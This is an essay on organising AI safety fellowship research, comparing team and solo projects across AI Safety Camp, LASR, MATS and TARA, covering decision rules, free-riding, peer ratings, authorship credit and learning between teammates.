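When teammates' work overlaps less, they need fewer meetings, but nobody can spot a mistake in a teammate's code or take over when that person is ill. A team can limit this risk by giving each part of the project a backup person who reruns some of the work every two weeks. If four fellows each back up one other, the team has to maintain four close links instead of the six it would need if every pair worked closely together.

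### Who decides when teammates disagree

The lead of an AI Safety Camp team is the obvious person to settle arguments. The lead proposed the plan and picked the members, and the camp gives them final responsibility for making sure the team runs well.

Leads can also prevent some arguments through the written proposal. The camp's template has prompts for the skills every member needs, the skills the lead lacks, what lies outside the project, and what the team will do if the plan fails. Leads can describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project, so that a team that falls behind can switch to the smaller version instead of having to invent one during an argument.

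In the megastream, the primary mentor makes the main decisions at key milestones, which leaves many daily choices to the fellows. A team of equals has to agree on its own rule for making decisions. Brooks taught a software engineering laboratory more than 20 times and came to insist that even teams of four choose a manager and a separate architect, according to a passage quoted in *Fred Brooks*. In a fellowship, one person could track dates and tasks while another has the final say on experiment design.

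How a team should settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. If two fellows disagree about whether a method works, they can run the smallest test that would change one person's mind. If they disagree about which experiment matters more, a test may not help, and the person in charge should decide by a set date. A change to the paper's main claim should go to the mentor. Teams shouldn't suppress disagreement, which the US National Cancer Institute's guidance on team science describes as both a resource and a challenge.

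Teams can agree on such rules more easily before they have anything to argue about. The US National Institutes of Health's *Collaboration Agreement Template* helps research teams discuss their values, expectations and processes at the start. *How we spent our first two weeks* describes how Aether, an independent AI safety group, used that time to reach a shared understanding among its members. They discussed what good research looks like, compared research areas and made a project management plan. A fellowship team with 12 weeks could spare a day for this, but not two weeks.

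A rule that relies on the lead fails if the lead is absent. In 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis led AISC's Cyborgism team, which explored ways for people to think and write with language models. He had eleven participants, far more than the camp's teams usually have. He fell ill at the start and later often had to put other commitments first. The participants still made progress on six projects, with regular advice from an outside collaborator experienced in prompting models.

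Splitting into six projects probably helped. Twelve people on one project would have had 66 pairs to coordinate and no lead to make decisions, whereas a group of two or three can settle most things in a conversation. The evidence for the team's success is thin, since it comes from the team's own summary, which GPT-4 mostly wrote. The participants also didn't have to produce a joint paper, which would have been much harder without a lead. A team that does have to write a joint paper should name a deputy in the first week.

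### Early signs of trouble

Most of these signs can appear within the first month, while there is still time to change the plan or the team.

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| No experiment has run from start to finish by week 3 | Cut it down to one model and a few examples until it runs |
| The team misses its first milestone | Switch to the least ambitious version of the project before considering extra people |
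| Several people are waiting for the same teammate | Have the backup person take over some of the work |
| The same argument comes up at two meetings in a row | Agree on a test, or on who will decide and when |
| Every update contains only good news | The mentor asks each week what failed |
| Members describe the paper's main claim differently | Write the abstract together, or formally split the project |
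| Meetings break up the whole week | Move them to one or two days and use written updates |
| The lead misses two meetings | The deputy takes over and tells program staff |
| One member has little to report | Someone asks privately what is wrong that week |

Teams can easily mistake a lack of bad news for success. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats prompt reporting of negative results as one of the strongest signs that researchers feel safe. The post also warns that too many meetings harm people who need to concentrate for long periods.

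A change of direction isn't always a problem. One AISC team in 2023 planned to study variations on an algorithm for "soft optimization", which means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes, but spent most of its time on the philosophy of agents. Another team tried to develop its lead's method of training a language model through debates with itself, but found fundamental problems with the method. Changing or abandoning a flawed plan is a useful result if the team does it deliberately. It is more worrying when members drift into separate topics without noticing that they no longer have a joint paper.

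Some teams need outside help. In *About my Job*, a senior research manager at MATS describes advising colleagues on difficult situations with fellows and mentors, and running weekly meetings where the London staff discuss anonymised cases. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, instructors on an MIT research course use weekly meetings to check whether students contribute equally and give one another fair credit, and have broken up a team when absolutely necessary. An organiser who has to break up a team should do it early and give each fellow a part of the project that one person can finish.

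## Preventing and handling free-riding

Free-riding means doing less than one's agreed share of the work while still benefiting from the joint result. A team member with nothing to report for two weeks may be free-riding or working late every night on a bug. Teammates often can't tell which, and a wrong guess can do more damage than the missing work.

### Why a fellow might do less in a team

Suppose a fellow could give up a weekend to rerun an experiment properly. The fellow values the free weekend at 6, and the rerun would add 10, in the same units, to the expected value of the paper. A fellow working alone would do the work, for a net gain of 4.

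In a team of four that splits the paper's value equally, each member gains only 2.5 from the rerun. Whoever does it ends up 3.5 worse off, so nobody does it. If all four made one such effort, each would put in 6, receive 10 and again end up 4 ahead. But a member who skipped the work while the other three did theirs would gain 7.5 without putting in any effort.

Coauthors don't really split the credit for a paper, since each can list it in full on a CV. Each member then gains 10 from the rerun, so doing it is worthwhile even for someone entirely selfish. The temptation to free-ride comes from the chance that a teammate would do it anyway. If that chance is *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* on average, which is more than the sure gain of 4 from doing the rerun oneself if *p* is above 40%.

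Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. If everyone reasons the same way and nobody coordinates, the team settles at the point where acting and waiting are equally attractive. For a job that only one person needs to do, this gives:

| Team size | Chance that a given member does the job | Chance that nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 23% | 46% |
| 4 | 16% | 51% |

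In a team of four, a job that everyone wants done stays undone about half the time. The team can easily fix this by naming one person to do the rerun. That person then knows nobody else will do it, so doing it is worth 4 to them, compared with 0 for leaving it undone. Real fellowships fall somewhere between the two versions of the model, depending on their authorship rules and on how much employers care about who is first author.

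The model also leaves out guilt and loyalty, which can be strong. *Letting Down the Team?* reports two field experiments on people whose pay depended partly on a teammate. In one, they worked as if they valued a dollar for the teammate at two-thirds of a dollar for themselves. In the other, they worked as if they valued it at two dollars for themselves. Even two-thirds would be enough to make the rerun worthwhile for a fellow on the team that splits the value, because 2.5 plus two-thirds of the teammates' 7.5 is 7.5, which exceeds the cost of 6. But people may care less about each of three teammates than about one. The participants also had chances to meet repeatedly, which is more typical of fellows who share an office than of an online team.

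### Social loafing in experiments

People tend to put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies and found an average drop of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, the average group member works less hard than about two-thirds of people working alone. Most of the studies were short laboratory experiments with tasks such as shouting, clapping or listing ideas.

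People loafed less, or not at all, when somebody could evaluate their individual contribution and when the task meant something to them. They also loafed less in small groups, among friends, and when their contribution was different from everyone else's. They tended to loaf when they expected their teammates to do well, but not when they expected them to do badly.

A fellowship team meets most of these conditions. It has only three to five people, they competed for their places, and most of them care about the subject. If they divide the paper sensibly, each contributes something that nobody else does. Evaluation is the weak point, because outsiders see one paper and may not know who did what. Both high and low expectations of teammates can also cause trouble. A fellow with a brilliant programmer on the team may leave the code to that person, and a conscientious fellow who expects little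 from a teammate may quietly do that teammate's work. The second case is harder to spot, since the paper stays on schedule until the conscientious fellow burns out.

### Telling free-riding from other problems

| Problem | What teammates may see | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Someone who could do the work keeps leaving it to others | A private talk, then one named task with a date |
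| Being stuck | Long hours, vague updates and nothing to show | An afternoon of working together, or a smaller task |
| Mismatch | Slow or careless work on tasks that don't fit the person's skills | A swap of tasks |
| Dropping out | Missed meetings and unanswered messages | A quick decision on whether the person is staying, then a handover |

Asking what the person tried this week is a good way to start. Someone who is stuck can usually describe several failed attempts in detail, while a free-rider often has little to describe. The answer is less useful when someone is embarrassed about not understanding the work.

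A mismatch in skill is particularly easy to mistake for free-riding, because a partner who is lost can look much like one who isn't trying. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time training program in Sydney and Melbourne, had participants code with a different partner each week. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, the organisers hoped that mixing levels of experience would help people learn, but some participants felt that differences in skill held them back, and people weren't always fully engaged in their pairs.

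### Why part-time, unpaid teams are more exposed

AI Safety Camp members fit their projects around a degree or a day job, so the burden of project work can jump without warning. In exam week, the burden of the weekend's work may rise from 6 to 12, and then even a fellow working alone wouldn't do it.

A full-time fellow has fewer competing duties and more to lose by leaving. LASR's £15,000 is about £29 an hour. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that MATS paid $30 an hour in that program. AI Safety Camp's $1,000 stipend comes to less than $8 an hour for members who receive it, and many may get nothing.

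Problems also take longer to surface when a team meets only weekly. A full-time team in one office notices an absence the same day, but a member who misses two weekly meetings in a row goes unseen for three weeks, almost a quarter of the program. Program staff may not notice either. The camp's ninth edition had 159 participants and two staff, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students' *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023) describes an early round of SPAR with 38 participants. The organisers left projects largely to the mentors, and later regretted being less able to see which projects were going off track.

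No AI safety fellowship appears to publish how often teammates contribute unequally or what share of team members drop out. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, found that very few survey respondents reported bad experiences, and that these involved frustration with team organisation and project outcomes. But only 24 people responded, about a tenth of all participants, and people who had quit a project were probably among the least likely to respond.

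The nearest figures come from rather different programs. MATS reported that everyone in its spring 2024 extension worked full-time and nobody left early, but they had already been through the main program and chosen to continue. At TARA, 19 of 21 participants finished the 14 weeks, which is encouraging for a part-time course, though TARA mostly taught a set curriculum in person on full-day Saturdays.

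Even a low dropout rate affects many teams. If each member of a four-person team independently had a roughly 10% chance of leaving, as in TARA, about a third of teams would lose at least one member. An individual project would have only a 10% chance of losing its fellow, but that would end the project.

### Safeguards during the project

AI Safety Camp first screens prospective leads for commitment, because a lead's absence would hurt a project most. It is about to recruit a team for them and needs to know "that you will not let your team down." When leads then interview applicants, they learn more by asking which ten hours a week applicants will set aside than by asking whether they are committed.

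Once the project starts, every task should have one named owner and a deadline. The model shows why this matters for tasks that anyone could do, and it matters most for dull ones, such as cleaning data or checking references. Named ownership also makes each person's contribution visible, which Karau and Williams found to be one of the best protections against loafing.

A visible work log helps for the same reason. Each member can write a few lines a week on what they tried, what happened and what they will do next. *Peer Pressure and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Corgnet, Hernán González and Rassenti, 2013) reports an experiment on virtual workplaces in which peer pressure allowed groups with team incentives to perform as well as groups with individual ones. The log shouldn't count hours or lines of code, though. A coding agent can produce thousands of lines in an afternoon, and a fellow who submits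 them unread leaves the real work to whichever teammate checks them. The log should also have room for help given to others, which would otherwise go unrecorded.

Some problems won't come up in a log or a team meeting. Mentors or staff can hold a ten-minute private talk with every member every two weeks, so that nobody has to ask for one and seem to be accusing a teammate. On an AI Safety Camp team, members also need an organiser to talk to, because the person falling short may be the lead. LASR Labs emphasises group accountability but also provides "accountability and productivity assistance" from the program, which seems wise because three fellows who like each other may put up with a lot before they complain.

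If someone appears to be free-riding, the conversation should start with a specific missed commitment, such as the baselines due last Friday, and the question of what got in the way. If there is no good reason, the fellow should get one small task with a near deadline. If the fellow misses that deadline too, program staff should step in, and can reduce the fellow's role, so that teammates don't have to act as both colleagues and judges.

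### Stipends, bonds and a rule for leaving

Remmelt Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, describes stipends as a commitment device, which makes it harder for people to back out later. The funding proposal offered $1,500 to each lead and $1,000 to each team member, provided they said the money would help their work. Leads would be paid first, then members in low-income countries, then everyone else. Paying leads first makes sense when money is short, because a team suffers more from losing its lead than from losing another member. The fundraiser brought in about $45,000, far below the $300,000 that would have covered stipends for 40 projects.

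A stipend only commits people if they lose it by leaving. Money paid in advance may free a fellow from a side job but gives no reason to stay. Monthly payments that stop when someone leaves discourage quitting, though not coasting. For Chris Leong, who led a project in an earlier edition, the weekly meetings seem to have provided the commitment. Leong commented on the fundraiser that the stipend had reduced money worries and that the meetings had prompted work that would otherwise have been put off.

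TARA charged each participant a bond of 150 Australian dollars, and refunded it with an extra 15 dollars if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. Because everyone paid the bond, there is no way to tell how much it contributed to the high completion rate. A program that copies this scheme should waive the bond for people who can't afford it.

Some people will leave anyway, often for good reasons such as a job offer or an illness. A written rule from the first week spares the team from inventing one while annoyed. For a part-time team it might read:

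- Anyone who expects to miss a meeting tells the team beforehand.
- After a week of silence, the lead or a staff member contacts the person privately. After two weeks, the team reassigns their tasks.
- Anyone may leave without explaining why to teammates, but hands over code, data and notes within three days.
- The team settles the person's credit under the authorship rules it agreed at the start.

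Leaving a team should be easy. A member who has partly stopped working can set the project back more than one who has left, because the team keeps waiting for their part.

### Peer ratings

Universities have tried to reduce free-riding by asking students to rate one another. O'Neill, Boyce and McLarnon (2020), in *Team Health and Project Quality Are Improved*, studied 873 students in 162 teams of just over five members on average, across three successive years of an introductory psychology course. At the end of the project, students rated each teammate on commitment, communication, focus, high standards, and relevant knowledge and skills. In the second year, these ratings determined 4% of a student's course grade. In the other two years, students got credit just for submitting their ratings.

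| Cohort | Did the ratings affect grades? | Average project grade | Team health (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 77.1 | 3.96 |
| Second | Yes | 86.0 | 4.47 |
| Third | No | 80.5 | 4.18 |

"Team health" is the students' own assessment of how well their team communicated, adapted, got along and learned. Comparing the second and third cohorts is fairer, because the instructor had clarified the project and moved the class to a better hour after the first year. Project grades in those two cohorts differed by 5.5 points, which is a large gap for a measure that takes so little effort.

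The ratings may not explain all of the difference in marks. The researchers did not randomly assign students to conditions, and a different pair of teaching assistants marked the projects each year. The assistants shared a marking guide and didn't know the hypotheses, but one pair could still have marked more generously.

Fellowships don't give grades, so *Nonbinding Peer Review and Effort in Teams* (Behrens and Chemin, 2020) may be more relevant to them. Members of randomly selected teams reviewed one another's effort in a confidential online survey, with no reward or penalty attached. Effort and productivity rose, and morale did not fall. The effects were stronger for less able people in less able teams.

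Other results are less encouraging. In the laboratory experiments of *Peer Evaluation and Team Performance*, groups of three worked on a complex problem, and in some groups peer evaluations determined each member's share of the pay. Those groups worked longer and talked more, but their answers were not significantly better. *The impact of peer evaluation on team effort, productivity, motivation and performance* examined global virtual teams that used peer evaluations during their projects. These teams reported more effort but had lower motivation and average productivity, and their performance did not clearly improve.

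Ratings seem to make people work more, but only sometimes improve the quality of their work. A fellowship project is closer to a complex problem than to an undergraduate assignment, so I would use ratings mainly to catch trouble early. A short confidential form in weeks 4 and 8 could ask what each teammate has contributed and what should change. O'Neill and colleagues also favour feedback around the midpoint, when people still have time to act on it.

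Staff should read the forms and keep the scores to themselves. In a team of three, each fellow gets only two ratings and can easily guess who gave the low one. Two friends can also agree to rate the third member poorly. Staff should be especially cautious with self-ratings, since a field experiment by Gerhard Riener and co-authors found a significant self-serving bias when students assessed contributions to group projects. Because of this bias, staff shouldn't infer dishonesty just because each member of a three-person team claims 40% of the work.

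### Stalls in individual projects

Free-riding isn't possible on a solo project, but a solo fellow also has no teammate to notice if they stop working. TARA's graduates estimated their chance of completing the same curriculum independently at 42% on average, and nine of the 19 estimated it at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just finished a program they liked, but the estimates suggest that many capable people doubt they would keep going alone.

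Mentors may not be involved enough to prevent free-riding. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, based on interviews about an older format of the camp, reports that participants liked working in groups with some extra motivational structure, but most mentors did not put in many hours. Solo MATS fellows get more supervision, with a weekly mentor meeting and usually a research manager, but a fellow who dreads an experiment can still spend two weeks reading papers instead and count that as progress.

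Organisers can give solo fellows some of a team's accountability without making them share a project. Two fellows working on related topics could meet for ten minutes each morning, show each other what they produced the day before, and say what they will finish next. This takes about 2% of a full-time week. The partners should know enough about each other's work to notice when a literature review has gone on too long.

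## Assigning credit on the resulting papers

Every member of a team can list its paper on a CV, but readers decide how much credit each member gets. For many fellows it is their first paper, and a hiring manager or PhD admissions committee may have little else to go on. LASR Labs tells applicants that they will leave with a published result and evidence that they can do research. A paper by four fellows is weak evidence about any one of them unless readers can find out who did what.

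### How machine learning papers show credit

Machine learning has no single rulebook for authorship, but most papers follow similar conventions:

- The first author usually did the most work, and other contributors follow roughly in order of how much they did.
- The last place usually goes to the senior researcher who guided the project.
- A star or dagger beside several names means that those people contributed equally. If they also contributed the most, they are co-first authors.
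- The corresponding author answers questions about the paper.
- A contribution statement, usually near the end, describes what each person did.

Readers see the order of names far more often than the footnotes that mark equal contribution. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026), a study of biomedical papers, reports that funders and hiring panels often use author order as a proxy for leadership and contribution. Citations also favour the first author, because researchers usually shorten a list of three or more authors to the first author's name and "et al.", even when others contributed equally.

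### Credit on papers by fellows

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies a flaw in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find interpretable features inside language models. The four LASR fellows are listed first, each with a star for equal contribution. Satvik Golechha, an independent researcher at the time, is fifth, and the supervisor, Joseph Bloom, is last.

A later LASR team assigned credit in much the same way. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested low-compute classifiers that flag conversations where serious harm is possible. All four fellows have stars by their names, and three researchers from other institutions are listed after them. The last is Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Cambridge, one of LASR's supervisors.

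Neither team explains beside the names how it ordered the four equal contributors, and neither order is alphabetical. Alex McKenzie, one of four equal contributors, holds two of the most visible positions as first author and only corresponding author.

Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, who worked as a pair at MATS, were more explicit about credit. Their paper *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured which sentences in a model's written reasoning matter most to its answer. According to a footnote, the two fellows share equal credit and a coin flip decided their order. A coin flip also decided the order of the two senior authors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who are listed last.

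Four months later the pair published a follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), and this time a coin flip put Macar first. The paper again gives the fellows equal credit, and both are corresponding authors on both papers. Two coin flips had only a 50% chance of giving each fellow one first authorship. A pair that expects to write two papers could guarantee this by agreeing to swap the order for the second.

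The second paper cites the first as "Bogdan et al., 2025", which omits Macar's name even though Macar contributed equally to the first paper and is first author of the second. Two-author papers, including those a fellow writes with just one mentor, avoid this problem because citations name both authors. Adam Karvonen, the only fellow named on his MATS poster, and Samuel Marks wrote a study of how language models screen résumés, which Macar and colleagues cite as "Karvonen & Marks (2025)".

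An employer can't learn what each person did from stars for equal contribution or coin flips for name order. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) includes a statement of individual contributions. Lange conceived and coded core parts of an automated reviewer for research papers. Shengran Hu improved it, ran its benchmarks and checked the code behind papers that AI had written. David Ha and Jeff Clune gave overall guidance. An employer who needs someone to build evaluation tools would learn much more from this than from the order of names. But the statement leaves some doubt about who did what, because Yamada, Lange and Chris Lu share first place and each "led the writing of the paper".

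### Full and fractional counting

Full counting gives every author credit for one whole paper. Fractional counting divides the paper among its authors, so each of four gets a quarter. The shares are smaller still if senior authors count too:

| One fellow's record | Full counting | Fractional, fellows only | Fractional, all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper with a mentor and nobody else | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
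| Both papers by the MATS pair | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The LASR paper by Chanin and colleagues | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| The LASR paper by McKenzie and colleagues | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Bogdan and Macar each have twice as many papers as the solo fellow under full counting, but all three get equal credit under fractional counting. The LASR fellows get as much credit as the solo fellow under full counting, but a third as much or less under either fractional method.

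Neither fractional nor full counting measures work well. A LASR fellow spends 12 full-time weeks on a paper, about as long as a solo MATS fellow, so a quarter of the credit undervalues that work. Full counting makes it too easy to gain credit by adding names. If four fellows each wrote a paper alone and then put one another's names on all four, each CV would go from one paper to four even though nobody had done more research.

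Full counting is reasonable for a fellow's CV, where the reader can see each paper's other authors, but it is misleading for a program's total output, because adding up the CVs of a four-person team counts one paper four times.

### How universities reward joint work

In *Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015) studied why scientists collaborate on some projects and not others, using the yearly research activity of 661 MIT faculty scientists over three decades. Working together may be more productive, but collaborators must share the credit.

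NBER's *Scientific Teamwork*, which summarises this work, points out that the shares of credit depend on changing norms rather than anyone's design. If every contributor received generous credit, scientists would have a reason to collaborate even on projects they could do better separately. Credit therefore has to be somewhat scarce, as the example of four fellows trading names also suggests.

MIT professors can turn down a joint project if the credit doesn't justify the work, but LASR fellows agree to join a team before they know their project, so they have to share credit to take part. LASR can at least set the rules for the author list in advance, though it can't control how employers interpret the list.

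Some people may also get less credit than their coauthors for the same joint paper. Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, studied 476 men and 137 women who came up for tenure at leading US economics departments between 1985 and 2014. About 73% of the men and 52% of the women got it. The table shows how much each additional paper was associated with a higher chance of tenure, after adjusting for citations, journal quality and other factors:

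| Additional paper | Men (percentage points) | Women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Written with others | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Written only with men | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Written only with women | 8.4 | 10.4 |

A joint paper counted almost four-fifths as much toward tenure as a solo one for men, but less than a third as much for women. The figure for men is much closer to full counting than to fractional counting. About 37% of women who wrote all their papers with others received tenure, compared with 72% of men who did the same. The penalty clearly came from papers women wrote with men, though the estimate for papers they wrote with other women is imprecise. Sarsons and colleagues estimate that the unequal treatment of joint papers explains about 39% of the gap in tenure rates between men and women.

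Tenure records can't rule out that women contributed less to these papers, so the researchers ran two experiments in which they knew what each person had done. In the first, men and women took quizzes on their own, and 506 other participants predicted how they would do on a second quiz. Some saw each person's first score, while others saw only the combined score of a man and a woman. On five-point maths quizzes, participants who saw combined scores predicted that the woman would score about a quarter of a point lower than the man. Among those who saw individual scores, predictions for men and women didn't differ significantly.

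In the second experiment, 479 recruiters chose job candidates from short résumés. When recruiters saw individual scores, gender made no difference. When they saw joint scores, gender still had no significant effect overall, but male and female recruiters chose differently. Men's odds of choosing a woman were 25% lower on a vocabulary task, with no clear difference on a number-search task. Women's odds of choosing a woman were 34% to 39% higher, depending on the task. Most of these differences shrank after the researchers accounted for recruiters' beliefs about which gender was better at the task.

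Author order may affect how credit is assigned. Inside Higher Ed reported that Sarsons found no similar effect among sociologists, although that sample was small. This may be because sociologists put the lead author first, whereas economists list authors alphabetically. Another possible reason, which Sarsons and colleagues suggest, is that sociology has more women and so is less likely to seem like a male subject.

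The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to fellowships. A tenure committee reviews years of papers by an established academic, while a fellow may have one paper from a 12-week program. But evaluators of fellows probably also rely on their expectations when they can't see who did what. The order of names on a machine learning paper normally gives some information about this, but a team that marks all four fellows as equal contributors removes most of that information. This may hurt fellows from whom readers expect less, such as an undergraduate whose teammates all have doctorates.

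Fellows may not realise that credit for a joint paper can differ by gender. In a survey by Sarsons and colleagues, male and female economists expected almost exactly the same benefit from a joint paper. Organisers should therefore require a contribution statement on every team paper, so that nobody has to ask for one.

### A procedure for agreeing on authorship

A team can avoid most authorship disputes by settling the rules before anyone knows whom they will favour. A reasonable procedure for 12 weeks would be:

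1. In week 1, the team writes down what makes someone an author, what makes someone an equal contributor, how it will order the equals and where the mentor's name will go. It also chooses someone to settle disputes.
2. Each week, members record their ideas, experiments, code, checking and writing in the team's work log.
3. In week 6, everyone writes a sentence on what each member has contributed, including themselves. The team compares the sentences and changes the planned credit if it no longer fits.
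4. In week 10, the team agrees on the author order and the contribution statement, before the final rush to submit.

Asking people in week 6 to describe their teammates' work helps offset the tendency to overrate one's own. It also shows whether anyone's work has gone unnoticed. If nobody else mentions the fellow who spent two weeks fixing the data, the team can correct the omission while everyone still remembers what happened.

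For four full-time fellows, equal first authorship is a sensible default. Nobody knows in week 1 whose experiment will produce the main result, and fellows who expect equal credit have less reason to compete for the most exciting tasks. The team still needs a criterion, or someone who stopped working in week 5 will be listed as an equal first author. The team could require each equal contributor to take one major part of the project from design to final text.

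Hours and lines of code are a poor basis for credit, just as they are for the work log. If a coding agent did part of the work, credit for that part should go to the person who specified it and checked the results.

An AI Safety Camp team may need a different default. The project lead proposed the question and may work more hours than anyone else, which is a good case for listing them first. A lead who mainly advised could be listed last instead, as a supervisor would be. In the project proposal, the lead should say which position they will take, so that applicants know before they join.

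If team members who contributed equally draw lots for author order, they should do it in week 10. Drawing in week 1 would leave three people working for months knowing that someone else will be first author. A LASR fellow has only a one in four chance of being first, and the team may never write a second paper on which someone else could take that place. The team can share out other visible jobs, such as presenting the paper at a conference, writing the public summary or acting as corresponding author.

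The contribution statement should be specific enough for an employer to ask questions about. For a team testing whether one model can catch another sabotaging a coding task, it might read: "Amira built the shared code and reran the main results. Ben designed and ran the main experiments. Carla found and tested the simpler rival methods. Dev proposed the final research question, ran the follow-up experiments and led the writing."

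The mentor knows the work best but isn't the ideal judge of a dispute, because mentors have an interest in their own place on the paper and may hope to hire one of the fellows. The lead of an AI Safety Camp team is a coauthor and shouldn't decide either. A member of the program staff who isn't an author can ask for the mentor's view, read the work log and decide within a week.

### When someone leaves or only some continue

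The credit of someone who leaves should depend on what they contributed to the final paper. Their reason for leaving shouldn't matter.

| What happened | Suggested credit |
|---|---|
| A fellow leaves in week 2 after helping to compare possible questions | Thanks in the acknowledgements |
| A fellow leaves in week 7 after finishing baselines that the paper uses | Authorship, after the equal contributors |
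| A fellow leaves in week 7 and the team drops their experiment | Authorship if the experiment shaped the final design, otherwise thanks |
| A fellow leaves in week 11 with their part complete | Equal contribution |

Anyone who remains an author should read and approve the final version. The team should contact former members well before submitting, because many conferences don't let authors add names after the deadline.

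Credit is harder to assign fairly when only some fellows continue after the program. Suppose four fellows each work for 12 weeks, and one then spends another eight weeks on experiments that reviewers requested. That fellow has contributed 20 of the paper's 56 person-weeks, or 36%, and the others 21% each. Keeping the author order unchanged would ignore the extra work, but making that fellow the sole first author would be unfair to the other three, who together did almost two-thirds of the total.

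When one fellow keeps working on a paper after the first preprint, one solution is to move that fellow to the front of the author list and give them an extra sentence in the contribution statement, while everyone keeps their equal-contribution marks. If the later work answers a new question, it should become a new paper with its own author list. Both approaches favour people who can afford to keep working, so a program that funds extensions should offer them to the whole team before anyone changes the author order.

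### How employers read a team paper

Credit is easier to assign on a solo project because fewer people could have done the work. If the paper has one fellow and one mentor, the fellow almost certainly ran the experiments or worked out the argument. But the mentor may have chosen the question, as happens in some MATS streams, and a coding agent may have written much of the code. The paper is therefore good evidence that the fellow can complete a project, but much weaker evidence that they can choose one.

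That distinction matters because hiring managers care about research taste. LASR Labs reports that hiring managers at AI safety organisations call it one of the most important skills they look for, but this is second-hand, and LASR has an interest in saying so because it offers training in research taste. AI safety employers don't seem to have said publicly how they compare solo and shared first authorship. If they want taste, they can learn little about it from either kind of author list. An interviewer could learn more by asking why the fellow chose one experiment over another.

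The case for a team project is that much AI safety research is joint work. The two LASR papers have six and seven authors, and the two papers by Bogdan and Macar have four each. Employers need people who can hand over usable code and accept criticism of a favourite idea. Coauthorship alone is weak evidence of these skills, because an unhelpful teammate's name may be on the paper too. A supervisor who watched the team for three months can say much more in a reference.

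Shared first authorship doesn't rule out a career in the field. LASR says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, at employers including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI. Neel Nanda's fellows typically publish a paper as co-first authors, and by August 2025 seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Neither figure shows how the same people would have done with solo papers. Both programs choose strong applicants, and many LASR alumni have continued working with their supervisors, who can judge their ability without an author list.

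Some selectors also test people directly. Nanda asks applicants to his MATS stream to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and send him a write-up, because he wants the most promising people, not just those with the best credentials. An employer can use a similar test to let a candidate with a quarter of the credit for a paper show what they can do alone.

Authorship therefore probably matters most when someone is sorting through CVs, before any test or interview, and in PhD applications, which rely heavily on documents. A solo first-author paper probably has a modest advantage there over an equally good paper with four equal authors. Fellows on a team can recover much of that advantage by listing every author with the equal-contribution marks, adding a line about their own part, and asking the supervisor to confirm it in a reference.

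## What fellows learn from teammates and from working alone

Credit can help a fellow get a job, but doing the job well depends on what the fellow has learned. A fellowship can teach technical skill, such as running experiments on a language model without bugs that ruin the results. It can teach judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the time. It can also teach fellows to work with others, which includes writing code a colleague can use and telling a friend that an idea is bad.

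Shared projects probably teach technical skill better, and they offer far more practice in working with others. Individual projects give each fellow more decisions to make, which should help with judgement. Both advantages are easy to lose, because a team can give everyone the work they already know how to do, and a mentor can make all the interesting decisions for a solo fellow.

### How teammates teach each other

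Researchers rely on many habits that nobody writes down. A fellow who reads a teammate's code every day can see how the teammate tests a function before an expensive run or keeps track of forty nearly identical experiments. A solo fellow has to work out these habits or know to ask about them.

Teammates also catch errors early. A teammate may spot a bug an hour after it appears, while the person who wrote the code still remembers why they wrote it that way. A mentor who sees only a graph at the weekly meeting may miss the bug.

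In pair programming, two people work on the same code at one computer, usually with one typing while the other checks each line and thinks about what comes next. In MATS's *AI Oversight + Control*, a set of mentor listings from 2024, David Lindner of Google DeepMind preferred most projects to have several equal contributors. He expected this to make experimental work much faster and let fellows learn from each other through pair programming. Ethan Perez's projects at Anthropic had two to four full-time contributors, usually with a more experienced adviser closely involved. Both mentors had supervised or led many projects, but they described their preferences and did not report what fellows had learned.

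Explaining a result can teach the person explaining it. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) cites evidence that people solve problems better when they explain or justify aloud what they are doing. Several studies attribute the success of pair programming to the amount of talking it requires, rather than to having one person type while the other checks. Beginners often try to understand a program by building up from its details. Having to justify an idea to a partner may push them to start from the program's purpose, as experts do.

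### Experiments on pair programming

Hannay and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared pairs with people programming alone. Thirteen used students, four used professionals and one used both.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect of pairing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the code | 14 | 0.33 better |
| Time to finish | 11 | 0.54 faster |
| Total effort | 11 | 0.52 more |

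The estimate for effort is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. However, two of the experiments compared pairs with individuals who also formally inspected each other's work. When the researchers left out the experiments on whole teams, which include these two, pairing took clearly more effort (0.85).

The benefit for quality may be smaller than the table suggests. Journals are more likely to publish small studies if they find large effects. One adjustment for this reduced the quality benefit to 0.07, though another version left it unchanged. Results also varied so much between experiments that Hannay and colleagues answered "it depends" when asking whether pairs are better.

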